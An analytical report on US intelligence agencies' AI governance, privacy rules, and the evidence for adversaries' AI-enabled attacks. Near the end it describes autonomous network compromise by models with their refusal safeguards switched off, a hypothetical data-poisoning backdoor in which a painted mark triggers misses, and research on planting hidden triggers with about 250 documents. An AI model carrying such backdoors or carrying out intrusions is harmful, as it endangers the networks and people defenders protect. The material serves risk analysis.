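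This makes sense because a model that learned to find launchers in open desert may fail in a forest, and the command that operates in the forest is well placed to notice. However, the command that wants the model would also be grading it. NGA could limit this conflict of interest by keeping some test images to itself, so that nobody can tune a model to pass. It is less clear whether NGA could then block a bad model, because Whitworth acknowledged that the law gives his agency only a coordinating role.

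By 2026 the emphasis had moved toward speeding up the ATO itself. Speakers in the closing session called for automated ATO processes along with explainability, source verification and human judgment, according to INSA (2026). Software can quickly confirm that a system has the right security settings, but a secure system can still be wrong, and software cannot decide whether a detector with 9 percent precision is good enough for choosing targets.

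### Skilled reviewers

Human review also requires people who can tell when AI is wrong. Greg Ryckman of DIA told the 2026 summit that analysts who avoid AI risk becoming less relevant, but that those who lean on it too early may never develop the expertise to question it. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that he compared them to drivers who have always followed a navigation system and may not see that a suggested route makes no sense, as someone who knows the area can. Ryckman wanted technology to give analysts a strong starting point to build on, with its sources and methods visible.

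Junior analysts have traditionally learned by doing the searching and first drafts that AI now does fastest. An agency could preserve this training by having them work some questions without AI and compare the results, but it would lose some of the time the tools save.

### Checking that a use is lawful

Tim Kosiba of the NSA asked for access to more models and said in the same session that their use "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" compliance with the law, Defense One reported. Checking compliance is separate from checking accuracy, because a model's output can be accurate even when it draws on an American's messages that the agency had no authority to search.

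Two sets of rules matter most. Section 702 is a surveillance law that lets the NSA target foreigners overseas, and it also sweeps in the messages of Americans who talk to them. It lapsed in June 2026, though the program was still running the next month under earlier court approvals. Executive Order 12333 allows bulk collection abroad with no court supervision. Under both, agencies follow privacy rules for the Americans whose messages they pick up. Just Security argues that language models weaken three of these rules:

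- **Searching.** Under Section 702, the limits on searching for Americans apply when an analyst types in a name, email address or other identifier, which leaves a record. A model matches on meaning. An analyst could ask who is organizing a protest and get an American's name without ever typing it.
- **Masking.** Reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as USP1, and an analyst must file a request to see the name. A model might work out who it is from context, with no request.
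- **Retention.** Agencies generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless a senior official approves keeping it. A model could draft justifications far faster than any official could read them properly.

These arguments are about what models could do, and Just Security cites no case in which one did. But there is reason for concern even without AI, since the court that oversees Section 702 has called the FBI's violations of the program's search rules "persistent and widespread." If Kosiba's reviewers see only the analyst's question and the model's answer, they will miss some of these problems. They would also need a log of every record the model opened while producing the answer.

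In November 2024, ODNI issued interim guidance that applied Executive Order 12333 and related privacy rules to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The guidance requires lawful acquisition, safeguards for Americans' information and regular reviews, according to the summary in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024). Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that agencies wrote their rules for databases, while a trained model stores patterns rather than records, and calls the guidance an important first step toward closing that gap.

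### Who can verify any of this

The main criticism of the ethics principles is that they are general and that outsiders can verify very little. When a reporter asked in 2020 how ODNI would know whether agencies were following the principles, Huebner pointed to the records that the framework encourages staff to keep, which lawyers, inspectors general, and privacy and civil liberties officers could then read.

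That is a fair but incomplete answer. Inspectors general can see classified files that reporters cannot, and they will find it easier to investigate a system whose builders wrote down its purpose, limits and test results. But the framework sets no passing score, so inspectors have little to measure a weak answer against. The public learns even less than the inspectors do. Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* predicted that accountability would come mostly from internal legal review and classified inspections, and that the examples the public heard about would come largely from private companies. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls the combination of opaque AI and government secrecy a "double black box," as Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2026.

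Commercial models make the problem worse. To answer many of the framework's questions, an agency needs to know what data went into a system and how its makers changed it. An agency that rents a frontier model often cannot find this out, because suppliers tend to treat the information as a trade secret.

Congress has added some of the firm requirements that the framework lacks. Section 3334m of title 50, published by GovInfo, requires the DNI's AI policies to be consistent with the ethics principles and framework. It also gave the DNI a year from December 22, 2023, to set minimum guidelines for evaluating, monitoring and auditing models and for the documents that suppliers must provide, according to the full text on congress.wiki. Each agency must have a chief AI officer. Five months into the DNI's year, agencies had no common AI rules and were still setting their own limits, according to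 The Washington Times (2024).

### The 2026 directive and the change to "SI"

A separate governance framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 in 2024 banned some uses of AI, identified others as high-impact, and set minimum steps for managing risk. President Trump's directive of June 5, 2026, rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new directive included a promise to respect civil liberties but little explanation of how agencies should do so.

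According to the White House text, the directive does order a new governance policy within 90 days and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives the views of two former officials who are more favorable than EPIC. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes speed and safeguards as joint requirements of the directive, while Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change. Horowitz adds that such a system works only if the people who enforce it respect checks and balances, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. EPIC is right that the directive dropped specific bans without adding new ones. An agency head who is accountable for everything also has a very different role from the reviewer in the launcher example, who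 has to know how often one particular detector is wrong.

The ethics principles probably remain in effect after the directive, since they are four years older than the memorandum it rescinded and a separate law refers to them by name. Their label has changed, though. On September 29, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI." ODNI's index page listed "AI Ethics" in July and "SI Ethics" by November 21.

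A new label does not show that ODNI rewrote the document itself. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued. The same index still listed the Biden-era governance framework, also with "SI" in its title, five months after the president rescinded that framework.

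The law on the DNI's policies covers the 2020 principles "or any successor guidance," so it should also cover the renamed version. But under the same wording, a future DNI could replace the principles with weaker ones.

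## Warnings about adversaries that use AI

Officials at the summit also argue for moving quickly because of what rivals are doing. They have warned that adversaries use AI to deceive people, break into networks and make military decisions faster. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these warnings than for others, and the published accounts of the talks contain few examples.

| Warning | Who gave it | Claim | Example offered |
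|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A 2024 panel, "The Challenge of AI: Seeing is No Longer Believing" | Deepfakes make it harder to know which data to trust | None |
| Deception | A 2024 panel on threats to infrastructure | China used AI to interfere in Taiwan's election | The election itself, without details |
| Network attacks | Kathryn Knerler, ODNI's chief information security officer for the IC, 2025 | Sophisticated attacks are starting to use AI | None |
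| Military speed | Greg Ryckman of DIA, 2026 | Adversaries move faster and exploit "decision-making asymmetries" | None |
| Military speed | James Adams, DIA's director, 2026 | Adversaries are coordinating and using new technology | None involving AI |

### Fakes and elections

The deepfake panel included officials from NGA, the FBI and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to INSA's summary, they discussed how to verify that data is authentic and agreed that agencies should deploy AI cautiously. Fakes can mislead intelligence agencies because their analysts use public video and social media posts. A convincing fake of a missile convoy, for example, could end up in a report to the president.

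The remark about Taiwan came from a different panel, which spent most of its time on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into US infrastructure. INSA gives the remark one sentence and does not name the speaker. Microsoft had reported a case that supports it in April 2024. A Chinese group had posted audio, probably AI-generated, in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had dropped out of Taiwan's presidential race, appeared to endorse another candidate. YouTube removed the audio before many people heard it. The case is a documented attempt to use AI to influence voters, but it does not show that any votes changed.

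More recent official evidence is scarce. In its annual threat assessment, published in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls AI a defining technology of the century. But according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), there was no meaningful mention of disinformation or election interference by AI in the assessment or at the Senate hearing on it. At the equivalent hearing two years earlier, Avril Haines, then the DNI, had said that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine.

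This is probably because the government is looking for the threat less, though it could also mean that the threat has faded. Defense One reports that AI-made disinformation is still spreading, often with Chinese or Russian support, while the Trump administration and its party have dismantled much of the work against it and closed a State Department office.

### Attacks on networks

Knerler told the 2025 summit that she was seeing "more sophisticated attacks coming our way" that were beginning to use AI, according to GovCIO Media's *IC Officials Turn to AI to Bolster Cybersecurity Amid Rising Threats* (2025). Outsiders could not check this at the time because they had no incident to examine, but later evidence mostly supports her.

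Two months after she spoke, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although some of the passwords the model reported finding were invalid. Reports like this are among the best public evidence of state-linked misuse, because a developer can see what people ask its model to do. However, a developer can see only how its own model is used, and outsiders have to trust its judgment about who was behind the account.

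Officials do not always make clear whether the adversary they are describing is a state. At the March 2026 hearing, Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, cited an operation from the previous August in which someone used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One called it "China-run." Anthropic had published a very similar case that August and attributed it to a cybercriminal, without naming a state. If these are the same case, Gabbard's example is better evidence of how criminals use AI than of how a rival government does.

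In its threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community names China as the most active and persistent cyber threat and estimates that North Korea makes at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes. The section on cyber threats does not tie any country's attacks to AI. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised that section overall but criticized the document for hedging on specific operations now under way.

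Britain has been more forthcoming. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks that use AI. Attackers combine software built for testing defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel," so the attackers have gained speed and scale rather than new methods. It did not say how many of the attackers work for governments.

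Three weeks earlier, British experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements can be true. Some attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total.

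### What the models can do in a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has shown that the best models can do more than the documented attacks. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Only that April, AISI had announced that a model could complete a much easier simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

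Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78 percent success rate would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12, so Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78 percent.

The conditions favored the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would give an alert team some time to respond.

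Active defenders could greatly change the result. If an attack takes 20 steps and the security team has a 10 percent chance of noticing each one, the attacker has about a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the 20th power) of completing all 20 unnoticed. But the quickest run cost only about $50 in computing, so an attacker could try 40 companies for $2,000 and expect to get into about five.

The missing safeguards may matter less for a hostile state than for an ordinary criminal. A state can take an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and train it to stop refusing requests. According to AISI's summary of its tests, two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November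 2026, between March and June 2027. This projection is based on other tests, and nobody has yet shown an open model beating Zero Energy.

The danger is not limited to simulations like Zero Energy. Martin (2026) recounted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

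NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment in security. Officials who want organizations to spend more have a reason to sound alarmed, but Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also explained how AI adds to the risk. AI is finding old flaws much faster, and software companies now fix hundreds in one update. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so an organization that is slow to install it becomes an easier target.

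### Faster military decisions

The evidence is weakest for the third warning. Adams told the 2026 summit that adversaries are "leveraging new technology," according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, but Adams does not mention AI in the quoted remarks. Tim Kosiba of the NSA spoke of adversaries using advanced tools. Ryckman came closest to a claim about speed, but he does not name AI as the cause in INSA's summary of his talk.

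In the threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community states that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, but it does not say whose. The best-documented case is American, since Pentagon officials have described using Maven against Iran. Defense One notes that the 2025 assessment highlighted Russia's battlefield AI, particularly against drones. That is documented use by an adversary, but using AI to help shoot down drones does not show that Russian generals make decisions faster.

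The assessment also includes a forecast that drones, combined with AI and commercial satellite images, will put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries. This seems plausible given the war in Ukraine, where both sides already develop new measures and countermeasures within weeks. But no outsider can test a rival's command system as AISI tested a model, so a war may be the first real demonstration of what such a system can do.

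Adams also said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are cooperating. At another conference, he said this made it virtually useless to analyze one region in isolation, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The USA is building a digital intelligence network*. The agencies' joint assessment in March, however, called the relationships "limited and primarily bilateral" and warned that the phrase "adversary alignment" overstates them.

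The examples in the assessment are serious, but none involves sharing AI. North Korea sent more than 11,000 troops to Russia in 2024, and China sells Russia goods with both civilian and military uses. Adams spoke five months later, after much more of the war with Iran had taken place, and may have seen evidence that the public has not.

### Whether the threat calls for faster adoption

Ben Phelps, another ODNI security official, said at the 2025 summit that it used to take 12 to 18 months to get from an idea to an approved tool, by which time the technology was old or the need had passed. Ryckman told the 2026 audience that agencies could "recoil from the complexity" or embrace it and leap ahead, AFCEA (2026) reported. Brig. Gen. David Elsen, an intelligence officer at US Indo-Pacific Command, made the case for adopting AI most directly, at a separate conference held by the Special Competitive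 Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* summarizes his view that failing to adopt AI carries more risk than adopting it.

GovCIO Media reported Knerler's concern that adversaries could attack the AI that agencies use to protect their networks. Agencies have to defend every new system they add, and AI has a weakness that ordinary software does not, because an enemy can tamper with the data it learns from.

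An adversary could attack the launcher detector from the previous section by planting pictures in a public collection that the agency uses for training. In these pictures, every launcher with a certain painted mark carries the label "truck." The detector would learn this rule but still find 95 percent of launchers in the agency's tests, because none of the test pictures contains the mark. In a crisis, the adversary would paint the mark on its real launchers, and the detector would miss them. Human review of the alerts would not help, because these launchers would not trigger any.

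This kind of attack, called data poisoning, may be easier than people had believed, according to 2025 research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden trigger, even in larger models trained on far more data. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, so it is uncertain whether subtler sabotage would be as easy. ODNI's "secure and resilient" principle covers this risk only in general terms.

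The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues, as Martin reported, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes somebody else's server, whereas a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the same harm an attack would. Chismon expects AI-assisted attacks to grow as a result. His argument can support both urgency and caution, and the NCSC says in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can still do much to prepare.

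If China is moving fast enough to pose a real threat, agencies have good reason to reduce delays, but the threat alone does not establish which delays to cut. Suppose an agency waits 15 months, with nine months of contracting, four months in a queue for approval and two months of testing. Halving the contracting and the queue would save six and a half months and keep every test, while dropping the testing would save two months and lose the agency's best chance of finding a poisoned model.

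The warnings also call for different responses. If adversaries are spreading better fakes, analysts need more time to check sources. If attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, agencies should install fixes and replace exposed passwords, most of which they can do without a frontier model. Only the warning about military speed is a direct reason for quicker analysis, but an adversary has more reason to plant false reports if it expects the United States to act on them unchecked. Phelps wanted both speed and people who check the output.

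The strongest reply is that waiting also has risks. While the new system is being tested, the old one stays in use, and attackers with AI will keep finding flaws in it. Suppose an agency's network has a 2 percent chance each month of a serious breach that a new AI tool would prevent. Two months of testing then adds about a 4 percent chance of a breach. If one such tool in ten has a dangerous flaw that the tests would catch, and the flaw would lead to a breach half the time, testing removes a 5 percent chance of a breach. On these numbers, two months of testing is worth it, but a third month that finds nothing more would make the agency less safe.
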